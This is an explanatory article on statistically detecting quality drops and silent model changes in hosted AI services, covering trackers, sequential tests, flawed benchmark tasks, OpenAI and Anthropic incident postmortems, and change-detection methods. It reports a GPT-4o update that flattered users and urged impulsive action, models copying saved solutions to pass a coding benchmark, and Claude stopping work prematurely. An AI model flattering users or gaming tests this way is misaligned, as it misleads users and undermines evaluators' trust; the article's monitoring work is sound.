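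The tracker aistupidlevel.info repeats its tests more than MarginLab does. Every four hours, it gives each model seven programming tasks, with seven attempts at each. This directly measures how much results vary over short periods and can reveal changes within a day. The tracker also attaches a fingerprint of every prompt and check to each score, so that nobody mistakes a change in the test for a change in the model. But seven tasks are a very small sample of programming, and reporting six times a day creates many chances for a false alarm.

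### The problem with looking every day

After 20 independent tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. GardenBench tests up to 16 models a day, so it can reach 20 comparisons on the second day. MarginLab checks daily, weekly and monthly results, which overlap and so aren't independent. This makes the chance of a false alarm grow more slowly, but it still rises well beyond 5%.

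The simplest remedy is to require stronger evidence from each test. To keep the total risk of a false alarm at 5% over 20 tests, each test can use a level of 0.25%, which requires a difference of about 3 standard errors instead of 2. This becomes wasteful for a tracker that runs indefinitely, since the tester has to set the number of tests in advance.

An always-valid sequential test avoids this. It keeps a running score of the evidence, which the tester can check after every run. With MarginLab's baseline it could work as follows:

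1. Before starting, choose the baseline pass rate, 58%, and a lower rate that would be worth an alarm, such as 52%.
2. Set the score to 1.
3. After every pass, multiply the score by 0.52/0.58, or about 0.90. After every failure, multiply it by 0.48/0.42, or about 1.14.
4. Raise an alarm if the score ever reaches 20.

Each multiplier is the probability of a result at the lower rate divided by its probability at the baseline. If the true rate is still 58%, the expected multiplier is 1, so the expected score stays at 1 after every run. A score that can't go below zero and whose expected value stays at 1 has at most a 1-in-20 chance of ever reaching 20. The tester can therefore check the score as often as they like, for years, with a total false-alarm risk of at most 5%.

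If the true pass rate dropped to 52% at the start, the alarm would come after about 400 runs on average, or eight days at MarginLab's pace. The January results would not have triggered it, since 655 runs with 54% passes would give a score of about 4.6. Even choosing 54% as the lower rate with hindsight would give a score of only 8.

This test has a weakness in long-term monitoring. A typical day at the baseline rate, with 29 passes out of 50, multiplies the score by about 0.7, so after a few good months the score is close to zero and takes a long time to rise again after a real decline begins. A cumulative-sum chart solves this by resetting the score to 1 whenever it falls below 1. False alarms will then happen eventually, but the tester can choose how rare they are. With one check a day and an alarm threshold of 365, false alarms will be at least a year apart on average, and a drop to 52%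 will take a little over two weeks to detect.

*Testing SLO-type properties with the confidence sequence method* (2018) describes software for a related test, which compares a stream of passes and failures with a required success rate and stops once the evidence is strong enough. All of these methods still need a good baseline. If the true rate was 54% all along, a chart that assumes 58% will slowly accumulate evidence of a decline that never happened. The choice of lower rate also matters, because a chart set to detect a drop to 52% will barely react to a drop to 55%.

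### Broken tasks and leaked answers

A tracker also depends on the quality of its tasks, and audits found serious problems with those in SWE-Bench Pro. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports an audit of the 731 public tasks. An automated process backed by a researcher's judgement marked 200 as broken, and experienced software engineers marked 249. OpenAI estimated that about 30% were broken and withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark. A separate audit of the whole set, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, found that 15% to 24% of tasks were unsolvable.

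An impossible task fails every time, so it can't create a false decline, but it does make real changes look smaller. If 15 of 50 tasks can never pass, a 10-point fall in the pass rate on the other 35 appears as a 7-point fall overall. The tester also pays for 15 runs a day that provide no information.

Models can probably still pass most of the broken tasks. OpenAI reports that the best models' pass rate on the public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that passes 80.3% must be passing at least a third of the broken ones. Some have tests so incomplete that an unfinished solution passes, which could hide a decline. Others have tests that require details missing from the instructions, such as a particular name for a piece of code. A model can pass these by guessing the expected name, so an update that changes how it names things could change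 its score without making its code better or worse.

How much this affects MarginLab depends on how many of the 50 tasks it selected are broken. The most practical fix would be to drop the faulty tasks and recalculate every earlier score without them. If MarginLab replaced them with new tasks, new scores couldn't be compared with earlier ones unless it ran both sets side by side for a while.

Reusing tasks also gives the answers time to leak into training data. This doesn't affect a fixed snapshot, but its successor might be trained on the answers. The successor could then score higher on the tracker without being better at new work, or memorized answers could hide a real decline. Scale Labs tried to prevent this by choosing public projects with licences that might deter developers from training on them. Models can also find answers during the test. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds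 roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the testing company Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' saved histories instead of solving the tasks.

Cummins-Mburu and colleagues keep GardenBench's questions private for this reason, except for some examples that they print with answers. This keeps the questions out of public datasets, but the team still sends all of them to the providers on every run. A provider could easily recognise the test, because the requests are identical each time. A commenter on frontpage had the same worry about daily tests and suggested that a third party run the model. Another objected that this would leave out the provider's own service, which is what customers want tested.

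Keeping the questions private also prevents outsiders from checking the test. Because Chen and colleagues had published their data, Narayanan and Kapoor could show that every question in the 2023 prime-number test had the same right answer. Nobody outside GardenBench can check its bird photos in this way. The team could release each question after retiring it, along with all the models' answers, so that others could check the old results while the current questions stayed private.

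## Updates that OpenAI's and Anthropic's own tests missed

GardenBench and MarginLab have small budgets and only a customer's access to the models. OpenAI and Anthropic can run far larger tests and have full access to the weights and serving software, but both have released changes that made a product worse and fixed them only after users complained. Their published accounts of three such episodes, in April 2025, September 2025 and April 2026, describe seven changes. The company's tests showed nothing wrong with five of them before release, while in the other two cases the company had seen a sign of the problem and went ahead anyway.

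### A flattering update to GPT-4o

OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT on Thursday 24 and Friday 25 April 2025. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Researchers call this tendency to please "sycophancy". OpenAI watched early usage and feedback over the weekend and had decided by Sunday that the model was misbehaving, according to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). It changed the system prompt late that night as a quick patch. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI did not say how many people the update reached, but its *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* gives ChatGPT's weekly users as 500 million.

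OpenAI fine-tunes its models partly by reinforcement learning, in which a set of reward signals scores the model's answers and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The April update added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. People tend to reward answers that agree with them. OpenAI's early assessment was that this signal, together with changes to memory and data freshness, had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone.

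Before the launch, OpenAI ran automated evaluations and safety checks, had experts try the model by hand, and gave it to a small number of users in an A/B test, which compares how two groups respond to two versions. The automated evaluations looked good, and the users in the A/B test seemed to like the model. Some of the experts said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had not asked them to look for sycophancy, and none of its release tests measured it. OpenAI gave the users' approval more weight than the experts' impressions and launched the model.

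The A/B test was badly suited to finding this fault because it measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between answers and how much people used the product. A model that had learned to seek approval would do well on these measures. Testing ten times as many users would probably have produced the same result with greater statistical confidence.

A test for flattery needs an honest answer for comparison. For example, a tester could submit the same weak business plan twice, once as the user's own and once as a stranger's, and record how much higher the model rates it when it is the user's. If that gap is larger in the new version than in the old one, the model has become more sycophantic. Ordinary users noticed the problem within a weekend, so a few hundred such pairs would probably have been enough to detect it.

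An outsider would have needed to run the pairs in ChatGPT itself, because a pinned GPT-4o snapshot in the API would not have changed. The outsider should also have tested with memory on and off, since OpenAI found that memory sometimes made the flattery worse. But even an outsider who tested daily could have warned of the problem only a day or two before OpenAI acted. The same test would have been much more useful if OpenAI had run it in the week before the launch.

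### Three faults in Anthropic's servers

The degradation of Claude in August and September 2025 lasted much longer. Anthropic runs Claude on Amazon's Trainium chips, NVIDIA's GPUs and Google's TPUs. Customers reach it through Anthropic's own apps and API or through Amazon's and Google's cloud services. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) describes three separate faults that overlapped in time, all in this serving layer.

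The longest-lasting one was a routing error that went on for thirty days. From 5 August, Anthropic's software sent about 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for an upcoming version that could take in a million tokens of text. On 29 August, a routine load-balancing change made the error much more common. In the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. Anthropic corrected the routing on 4 September.

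On 25 August, a configuration mistake on the TPU servers began to corrupt some output. The models occasionally gave a high probability to a token that should almost never appear, so some English answers contained Thai or Chinese characters and some code contained syntax errors. This affected Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 until 28 August and Sonnet 4 until 2 September. It is probably the 56.5-hour fault in both Opus models that Willison (2025) mentions in *Anthropic status*, since the models and dates fit.

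The remaining fault was in the step that picks the next token. To save time, the sampler first narrows the choice to the most probable tokens. Anthropic used an approximate method for this, which is supposed to make mistakes only about the least likely candidates. It went wrong as follows:

1. The model computed its probabilities in 16-bit numbers, but the compiler, the program that translates Anthropic's code for the TPU, converted some operations to 32-bit. Different operations could then disagree about which token was the most probable, and that token sometimes disappeared from the choice.
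2. In December 2024 Anthropic added a workaround for one symptom of this.
3. In late August 2025 its engineers believed they had fixed the cause and removed the workaround.
4. That exposed a deeper bug in the approximate method, which for some batch sizes returned completely wrong candidates.

The same prompt could work once and fail the next time, and turning on debugging tools could change the result. Anthropic confirmed the fault in Haiku 3.5 and thought it had probably affected some Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 requests too. The company reversed the change for Haiku 3.5 on 4 September and for Opus 3 on 12 September.

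Users found the problem, and Anthropic thanked them in its incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), for detailed reports that helped to isolate the bugs. Complaints had jumped on 29 August, but Anthropic had no good way to link them to infrastructure changes and did not immediately suspect the load-balancing change made that day. Its privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not submitted as feedback. Its evaluations missed the degradation partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so it could still pass a task.

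Rare faults are hard to detect in a pass rate even when the model doesn't recover from them. Suppose a tester sends single questions with a normal pass rate of 55%, and every misrouted question fails. If 0.8% of questions are misrouted, the pass rate falls by 0.44 points, and the tester would need about 200,000 runs both before and after the change to have an 80% chance of detecting the fall. If 16% are misrouted, the pass rate falls by 8.8 points and about 500 runs in each period would be enough, but the misrouting rate was that high for only an hour.

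Many customers can still notice such a fault because each sends many requests. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message misrouted. If each request had an independent 0.8% chance of being misrouted, someone who sent 45 requests would have about a 30% chance of being affected. The actual errors were clustered, because a conversation that reached the wrong server tended to stay there. Some people therefore got a run of bad answers while others had no trouble, which helps explain why the reports seemed contradictory.

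The corrupted output was much easier to test for. English answers to English questions should contain no Thai characters, so the normal rate is close to zero and a program can count them without judging the answer's quality. If one answer in a thousand had a stray character, 3,000 requests would give a 95% chance of seeing at least one. But the test had to go through Anthropic's own service, because neither the corruption nor the sampling fault affected Amazon's or Google's cloud services, and the misrouting affected at most 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests at Amazon and fewer than four in a million at Google.

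Anthropic could also have tested for the sampling fault without a language model, by giving the same list of probabilities to the exact and approximate methods and checking that both keep the top token. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* quotes a commenter, Mike Hearn, who criticised the apparent lack of such unit tests and Anthropic's plan to rely more on evaluations instead. His criticism seems fair for the sampling step, although such a test would have caught the bug only if it covered the batch sizes that triggered it.

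### Three changes to Claude Code

In spring 2026 the faults were in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published on 23 April, traces the complaints to three changes, which also affected the Claude Agent SDK and Claude Cowork but not the API. Anthropic gives the models and dates but not the percentage of users affected.

**Lower reasoning effort, 4 March to 7 April.** Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes reasoned for so long that Claude Code seemed frozen, so Anthropic lowered the default effort from high to medium for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Its tests had shown slightly worse results and much shorter waits on most tasks at medium effort, and it judged the loss worth accepting. A message in the product announced the change, and users could switch back. Most stayed on the default, and many complained that the tool had become less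 intelligent. One Hacker News user didn't realise the default had changed until the quality collapsed, and lost about a day of work.

**Discarded reasoning, 26 March to 10 April.** Claude Code normally keeps Claude's earlier reasoning so that, at each turn, the model can use the reasoning behind its earlier edits. Anthropic's servers also cache a processed copy of the conversation, which makes the next request cheaper. They delete this copy after a period of inactivity, so the next request requires processing the whole conversation again. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints to Three* cites an extreme case described by Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, in which a user returns to a session of 900,000 tokens and one message uses a large part of their allowance.

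Anthropic meant to reduce that cost by removing old reasoning once, when a user returned after more than an hour. Because of a bug, the tool went on removing it at every later turn. From then on, Claude's context included the edits it had made but only the most recent block of its reasoning. If the user sent a message while Claude was in the middle of a step, the tool removed the reasoning for that step too. The removals also kept invalidating the cache, which Anthropic thinks is why some people used up their allowances unusually fast.

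The bug got past human and automated code review, several kinds of software tests and daily use by Anthropic's staff. It occurred only in sessions that had been idle, and two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce inside the company. Anthropic took more than a week to find the cause.

**A length limit, 16 to 20 April.** Claude Opus 4.7 tends to write a lot, so when Anthropic released it, it added a line to Claude Code's system prompt limiting Claude to 25 words between tool calls and 100 words in a final answer, unless the task needed more. Anthropic had found no harm in weeks of internal testing. After the complaints, it ran a wider set of evaluations while removing the prompt's lines to measure the effect of each, a method called ablation. On one evaluation, both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 scored 3% lower with the length limit. A single bad result among many evaluations can be chance,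 but the same drop in two models makes chance less likely. The drop also has a plausible explanation, since Anthropic had found that writing more made Opus 4.7 better at hard problems.

Anthropic gave its full explanation seven weeks after the first change, and a software executive criticised the delay in LeadDev. Users told Fortune (2026) that they had felt "gaslit" by the company's earlier responses. Anthropic says it began investigating in early March but had trouble distinguishing the reports from the usual variation in feedback. The three changes overlapped and affected different users at different times, which would have made this harder.

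### Which test would have caught which fault

Each test in the table is assumed to have been running already when the fault began. In the resumed-session test, a conversation sits idle for more than an hour and then continues.

| Fault | Test through the API | Product, fresh session | Product, resumed session | Flattery test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flattering GPT-4o | no, with a pinned snapshot | no, if it scores only correctness | no, if it scores only correctness | yes, in ChatGPT |
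| Routing error | only near the peak | only near the peak | only near the peak | no |
| Corrupted output | yes, by counting stray characters | yes, in the same way | yes, in the same way | no |
| Sampling fault | probably, with many repeats | perhaps | perhaps | no |
| Lower effort | no | only with many runs at the default setting | only with many runs at the default setting | no |
| Discarded reasoning | no | no | yes | no |
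| Length limit | no | only with thousands of runs | only with thousands of runs | no |

A fairly small test could check for the discarded reasoning. The tester gives Claude the same task in two sessions, asking it to choose between two designs and explain its choice. The tester continues one session immediately and leaves the other idle for 61 minutes. Both sessions get the same five follow-up requests, some of which make sense only in light of the explanation. With the bug, Claude should contradict itself more often in the session that was left idle. The test doesn't need a baseline from an earlier month because the uninterrupted session serves as the control.

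This test is easy to design in hindsight, but before 26 March nobody had much reason to think that an hour's pause mattered more than a long conversation, a second open window or a plug-in. There are too many combinations of such conditions to test them all, so a sensible compromise would be to find out which are common in real use and test those. Programmers often leave a session open over lunch or overnight, so resumed sessions should have been among the first conditions tested.

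### MarginLab's "Nominal" reading in April

MarginLab was testing Claude Code every day while two of these faults were active. On 6 April 2026, in the discussion *Claude Code is unusable for complex engineering tasks with the Feb updates*, StanAngeloff agreed with the complaints but said that MarginLab's tracker was showing "Nominal", which presumably meant that the pass rate had not fallen significantly below the baseline. StanAngeloff, the source for this reading, didn't specify whether it covered the day, the week or the month. Another commenter asked whether benchmarks wouldn't make such a decline trivial to confirm.

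MarginLab's reading is not evidence either way about the discarded reasoning. MarginLab gives Claude a fresh task each time and has no reason to leave it idle for an hour in the middle, so all of its runs could have been normal while people returning to old sessions had constant trouble.

The reading is more informative about medium effort, which had been the default for 33 days. According to *Marginlab Tracks Claude Code Opus 4.6 Drift*, a significant result required a change of about 4.8 points over a week or 2.3 points over a month. The monthly test would miss a true fall of 2.3 points about half the time, and one of 3.3 points about one time in five. So if "Nominal" described the month, it suggests that medium effort lowered Opus 4.6's score on these tasks by no more than a few points, which agrees with Anthropic's own finding of a slight loss. This inference holds only if MarginLab left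 the effort at its default and had collected its baseline before 4 March, because a later baseline would already have included medium effort.

MarginLab's tracker had almost no chance of detecting the length limit that followed. Its 200 runs over four days were only enough to detect a fall of about 7 points or more. Anthropic also introduced the limit on the day it released Opus 4.7, so a tracker that switched to the new model immediately could not have separated the effects of the two changes.

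One commenter suspected that Anthropic might treat benchmark runs better, particularly if MarginLab paid for them by the token. MarginLab's developers had said in January that they used an ordinary subscription, which weakens the point about payment. Anthropic could still have recognised the tasks, but the faults it later described are enough to explain a normal result without special treatment.

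Even a perfectly sensitive pass rate would miss part of what programmers care about. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, asked the maintainers of software projects to review code that had passed the automated tests of SWE-bench, an older benchmark of the same type. The maintainers would have rejected much of it (*Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main*, 2026). If an update made Claude's code untidier but still functional, maintainers would reject more of it, but the pass rate wouldn't change.

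### An audit of 6,852 Claude Code sessions

StanAngeloff reported the reading in a thread about an audit of real work, which Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chip company AMD, had published on GitHub as a complaint about Claude Code. *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (benvanik, 2026) contains a full text of the audit, which Claude wrote from one engineer's logs. It covers 6,852 session files and 234,760 tool calls from four projects between 30 January and 1 April 2026.

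| Measure | 30 Jan to 12 Feb | 13 Feb to 7 Mar | 8 to 23 Mar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files read for each edit | 6.6 | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| Edits to files Claude had not recently read | 6.2% | 24.2% | 33.7% |
| User interruptions per 1,000 tool calls | 0.9 | 1.9 | 5.9 |

A pass rate can miss the kind of decline these figures show. A programmer who edits a file without reading it may still produce working code, but is more likely to duplicate something or break the project's conventions. The audit lists examples of both.

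The dates of Anthropic's three changes do not match the audit well, although InfoQ wrote that the symptoms in the audit closely matched the causes Anthropic identified. The number of files read per edit fell from 21.8 in the last days of January to 6.3 in the first week of February and 2.8 by the week of 16 February. Most of the fall came before Anthropic made the first change on 4 March. The second change, which discarded reasoning, overlapped with only the last week of the logs, and the third, a length limit, came two weeks after they ended.

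Two earlier events fit the dates better. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in early February, and a new model can work differently without any fault. In *Opus 4.5 → 4.6*, Christie (2026) compared the two versions on 2,837 of his own tasks and found that the newer one made 44% more tool calls per task. On 9 February, according to Cherny, who posts on Hacker News as bcherny, Anthropic turned on adaptive thinking by default. This setting lets the model decide how long to reason, whereas it previously had a fixed budget. A user replying to one of Cherny's later comments read it as an admission that adaptive thinking sometimes allowed too little reasoning. If so, adaptive thinking may have contributed to the February decline, though Anthropic's report does not list it as a fault.

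The audit attributed the drop in quality to reduced reasoning, and noted that it coincided with Claude Code ceasing to show the reasoning to users in early March. Cherny answered that this change only hid the text and didn't affect the reasoning. He also suggested that Claude's analysis of the logs might have counted hidden reasoning as missing. This is a good answer to the point about timing, but the audit also had evidence of an earlier drop. Each block of reasoning leaves an encrypted signature in the log, and the audit used the signature's length to estimate how much the model had reasoned. By that estimate, the median amount of reasoning had already fallen by 67% in late February, before Claude Code began hiding it.

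The audit's estimated numbers of characters are doubtful because it calibrated the estimate on 7,146 blocks with visible text, and McCanna points out in *The text in Claude Code’s “Extended Thinking” output is not authentic* that the text Anthropic returns is a summary. A large fall in the length of the signatures is still worth explaining, since they contain the encrypted reasoning itself.

Other parts of the audit are weaker:

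- The engineer's work changed during the period, from one to three sessions at a time in February to between five and ten or more in March, across ten projects. Someone supervising ten sessions may well interrupt more often.
- A script that caught Claude trying to stop work too early fired 173 times after 8 March and never before. But the engineer wrote the script in response to that behaviour, so it may not have existed earlier. The counts by category also add up to 149, and the daily counts to 176.
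- The audit reports 80 times as many API requests in March as in February, when it counted 1,498. Its own percentages imply about 16,000 tool calls between 30 January and 12 February alone, so the February count is probably incomplete.

The decline may still have been real, and the change in how often Claude read a file before editing it is hard to dismiss. But the audit can't separate the effects of a worse tool from those of a new model, a new default setting and a heavier workload, which all came within a few weeks.

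### Usage logs and fixed tests

Logs include situations that a test's designer didn't think of, such as long sessions, lunch breaks and a project's unwritten rules. But the logged work is never the same twice, and the user learns, takes on harder projects and comes to expect more. Logs can also yield hundreds of measures, some of which will change by chance. Of Christie's 529 comparisons between Opus 4.5 and 4.6, only 21 were significant after he applied a Bonferroni correction, which makes the threshold stricter as the number of tests grows. The session audit made no such correction, even when comparing individual hours of the day, one of which had only 13 observations.

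A fixed test gives every version the same tasks and lets testers choose measures in advance, but it covers only the conditions that someone built into it. Users can turn their logs into fixed tests by saving sessions that go well and replaying them with each new release. For each session, they save the project as it was before the request, along with the conversation so far. A few dozen saved sessions would include some of the awkward conditions of real work, and users could also check whether Claude still reads the relevant files before it edits.

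A provider, unlike a single user, can track corrections across all its customers. The audit suggested that Anthropic count corrections such as "no, keep going" and treat a sudden rise as a warning. One engineer's workload can triple in a month, but the average over all customers changes more slowly. A sharp rise on the day of an update would also be hard to attribute to users' rising expectations, which grow gradually. Anthropic would have to automate the count to comply with the privacy rules that slowed it down in 2025.

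### What the companies changed afterwards

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to let behaviour problems block a launch, even if the only evidence was testers' impressions. It also said it would sometimes offer updates to volunteers first, and would announce even subtle changes to ChatGPT's models along with their known limitations. OpenAI published dated notices when it changed ChatGPT's models in 2026, which is some evidence that it kept its promise to announce changes. The promise about blocking launches is harder to check from outside, because a blocked update would leave no public record.

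After the 2025 faults, Anthropic said it had built more sensitive evaluations and added a check for unexpected characters. It also promised to run quality tests continuously on the systems that serve customers. In April 2026 it reported that it had immediately ruled out a fault in the API and the servers, which suggests that it had kept at least part of that promise. The new faults were in Claude Code, outside the API and the servers, where the same checks could not detect them.

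Anthropic's promises in 2026 addressed that layer. More of its staff would use the same version of Claude Code as the public. It would run a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to the system prompt, and it would release changes that might reduce intelligence gradually, after a longer trial. It also planned to give its automated code reviewer access to more of the surrounding code. When Anthropic went back and gave Opus 4.7 that context, the model found the bug that had discarded the reasoning, while Opus 4.6 did not.

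InfoQ reported a Reddit user's complaint that the system prompt still contained instructions to be brief after Anthropic had announced their removal. The user also said that a script written to counteract these instructions improved the results. The phrases the user quoted, such as "short and concise", are not the 25-word and 100-word limits that Anthropic said it had removed, so the user may have found other instructions that the announcement didn't cover. Comparing the full system prompts of the versions before and after 20 April would show whether this is the case.

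Anthropic restored the higher effort in April, setting Claude Code's default to high for most models and to an even higher level for Opus 4.7. It later made medium the default again for Claude Opus 5.5.

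## Statistical tests that detect a change in the served model

A change detector shows only whether a model has changed, so it needs no difficult tasks or graded answers. The tester can collect answers to the same prompts on two dates and test whether both sets could have come from the same distribution, meaning the same probability for every possible answer. Statisticians call this a two-sample problem. These tests can detect changes that don't affect a pass rate, and the cheapest costs 14 cents a year per model.

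### Comparing two sets of answers

In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) framed the question this way for hosted language models. They wanted to know whether companies hosting Meta's open Llama models were serving the weights Meta had published, but the same test can compare a service with itself a month earlier.

Long answers almost never repeat word for word, so counting exact matches reveals very little. Gao and colleagues instead score two answers to the same prompt by the number of positions at which they have the same token. A function that scores similarity in this way is a kernel, and theirs is a string kernel because it works on text. The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) is then

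average similarity within the old set + average similarity within the new set − 2 × average similarity between the sets

If the model hasn't changed, old answers resemble new answers as much as they resemble each other, and the discrepancy is close to zero. Suppose the prompt asks for a three-word sentence. The old answers are "dogs chase cats" and "dogs chase birds", and the new ones are "cats chase mice" and "cats chase birds". The two old answers match at two positions, and so do the two new ones. The four pairs of one old and one new answer match at 1, 1, 1 and 2 positions, an average of 1.25. The discrepancy is 2 + 2 − 2 × 1.25, or 1.5.

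A permutation test shows whether a discrepancy of 1.5 is larger than chance would usually produce. The tester pools all the answers, splits the pool at random into two new sets and recalculates the discrepancy, repeating this perhaps a thousand times. The p-value is the share of splits with a discrepancy at least as large as the original, and a p-value below 5% usually counts as a change. A real test needs many more answers than this example, which could never give a p-value below one third because four answers can form two pairs in only three ways.

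In their simulations, Gao and colleagues gave five open models the beginnings of 25 Wikipedia passages and collected about ten continuations of each, up to 50 tokens long. They compared the original models with versions that stored the weights less precisely or added a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern in the choice of words. The test's median power, the rate at which it detected a real change, was 77.4%. When they compared the original models with themselves, the test raised a false alarm 4% to 7% of the time, close to the intended 5%.

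Results varied widely between models, which the median doesn't show. The test always detected 8-bit rounding in the two largest Llama models but only 8% of the time in Llama 3.1 8B, barely above the false alarm rate. It was also weak at distinguishing 16-bit from 32-bit weights. It detected fine-tuning on code more than half the time after only 42 training steps, even though the test prompts came from Wikipedia. Fine-tuning changes weights throughout a model, so a prompt on an unrelated subject can reveal it. The much cheaper tests that came later rely on this effect.

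In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 endpoints, each a single model served by a single host. Eleven differed from both the 32-bit and the 16-bit version of Meta's weights. Each audit cost less than a dollar. Perplexity's endpoints failed every test, and its version of Llama 3 8B was about as far from the reference as GPT-3.5 Turbo, a different model. In the samples, Perplexity's answers seemed to vary less, possibly because of a different sampling setting.

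A host may have served a different version from the first day, so the 11 failures are not evidence of silent updates. Liang, one of the researchers, co-founded Together AI, whose endpoints passed all the tests. The researchers disclosed this and released the answers they collected, so others can repeat the analysis.

### Log-probability tracking

A sampled answer is an inefficient way to learn a model's probabilities, just as rolling a die is an inefficient way to find out whether someone has loaded it. Some APIs return the probabilities themselves, as logarithms, for the 5 to 20 most likely next tokens. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, built a test on these log-probabilities:

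1. Send the single letter "x" and request one token of output with its list of log-probabilities.
2. Repeat the request, for example ten times on each date.
3. For each token, average the log-probability over the requests of each date. If a token is missing from one list, use the lowest value on that list.
4. Take the absolute difference between the old and new averages for each token, then average these differences.
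5. Use a permutation test to see whether the result is larger than chance would explain.

The test uses log-probabilities rather than the sampled token, so sampling adds no noise. The log-probabilities still fluctuate because other customers' requests affect the order in which the computer adds numbers. Averaging over repeated requests reduces this fluctuation. Suppose one token's log-probability has a standard deviation of 0.02 across requests, and an update moves it from −0.50 to −0.46. With one request before the update and one after, the standard error of the difference is about 0.028, so the shift is only 1.4 standard errors. With ten requests before and ten after, the standard error falls to about 0.009, and the shift is about 4.5 standard errors.

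Chauvin and colleagues also created TinyChange, a benchmark for measuring how small a change a detector can find. It consists of 58 altered copies of an open model. Some were fine-tuned for 1 to 512 steps, with one real conversation per step. Others had random noise added to their weights or a fraction of their weights removed. The researchers applied the benchmark to five models and compared each copy with its original a thousand times.

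Each detector's score is the chance that a changed model produces a larger test result than an unchanged one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect detection scores 1. Log-probability tracking scored 0.915 overall, a set of 100 multiple-choice algebra questions scored 0.878, and the MMD test by Gao and colleagues scored 0.670. The uncertainty ranges of the first two overlap, so the overall result doesn't firmly establish that tracking is more accurate. Its advantage on very small changes is clearer. Tracking could reliably detect the removal of one weight in 1,024, while the algebra questions could do so only when about one in 16 was removed, and the MMD test only when half were. Tracking could also detect a single step of ordinary fine-tuning.

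All the detectors had trouble detecting changes made with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a kind of fine-tuning that trains only a small set of added weights. In one model, a single LoRA step changed the weights about 3,000 times less than an ordinary fine-tuning step. TinyChange used models with at most 8 billion weights, which are far smaller than the leading commercial models.

At the paper's prices of $3 per million input tokens and $12 per million output tokens, sending "x" once an hour costs $0.14 a year. Sending every prompt in the MMD test once an hour would cost $146 a year, and sending the algebra questions would cost $332. These figures assume one answer per prompt each hour, so a tester who pays $0.14 has to wait ten hours to collect ten samples. Taking ten new samples at once costs about $0.00016, which is about a thousandth of the MMD test's $0.16.

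The researchers then sent hourly requests to 189 endpoints from ten providers, for more than four months in total. They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. They could not know when a real change had happened, so they set a strict threshold and counted only test results at least 12 standard deviations above the recent average. Models with public weights accounted for 34 of the 37 suspected changes, although customers might expect these models to be the most stable. The researchers found no suspected changes on OpenAI's 19 endpoints.

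These are only suspected changes, because no provider confirmed one. Lambda and Nebius replied that they couldn't share details, and Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. xAI and Fireworks did not reply.

The main obstacle to wider use is access to log-probabilities. Only 23% of the endpoints that answered on OpenRouter, a gateway to many hosts, returned them. Providers can also make the requests more expensive by setting a minimum output length. On 24 September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 output tokens for GPT-4.1 requests through OpenRouter, though not through its own API.

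### Prompts where two tokens are tied

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that comes close to this sensitivity without log-probabilities. The test finds prompts for which a model has two almost equally likely first tokens, then checks whether the model continues to return both.

A model assigns every possible token a score, and the sampler turns the scores into probabilities. With two leading tokens, the probability of the first is

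1 / (1 + e^(−gap / temperature))

where the gap is the first token's score minus the second's. Dividing by a low temperature magnifies the gap. The table shows what happens when an update raises the first token's score by 0.01.

| Gap before and after | Probability at temperature 1 | Probability at temperature 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.01 | 50% to 50.25% | 50% to 73% |
| 0.10 to 0.11 | 52.50% to 52.75% | 99.995% to 99.998% |

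To have an 80% chance of detecting the change from 50% to 50.25%, a tester would need about 630,000 answers on each date. For the change from 50% to 73%, about 66 are enough. At still lower temperatures, this tiny update would make the model give the first token almost every time, and a handful of answers would be enough to detect it. The tokens have to be tied before the update, as the second row shows. If one token already leads by 0.10, a low temperature makes the model choose it almost every time, both before and after the update.

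Models round their scores, which can make two of them exactly equal. Such ties would almost never occur if the scores had unlimited digits. When two scores tie, small fluctuations in serving can change the model's choice, even at temperature zero. Finding ties takes trial and error, so the researchers sent random one-token prompts three times each at temperature zero and kept any prompt that produced more than one answer. With up to 2,000 prompts per endpoint, they found at least one tie on 78% of 131 commercial endpoints.

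The routine monitoring used five tied prompts, with 50 answers to each as the baseline and three at every check. Three answers are so few that an unchanged model that splits evenly between two tokens on a prompt will give the same token all three times in a quarter of checks. The chance of this happening on all five prompts in one check is only about 1 in 1,000 if the prompts vary independently, which might not be true when the server is busy.

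On TinyChange, this method scored 0.90 overall and 0.87 for a single fine-tuning step. Hourly checks cost $2.20 a year at the same prices as before. The MMD test scored only 0.61 for the same money, even at temperature zero, and needed $67 a year to reach 0.88.

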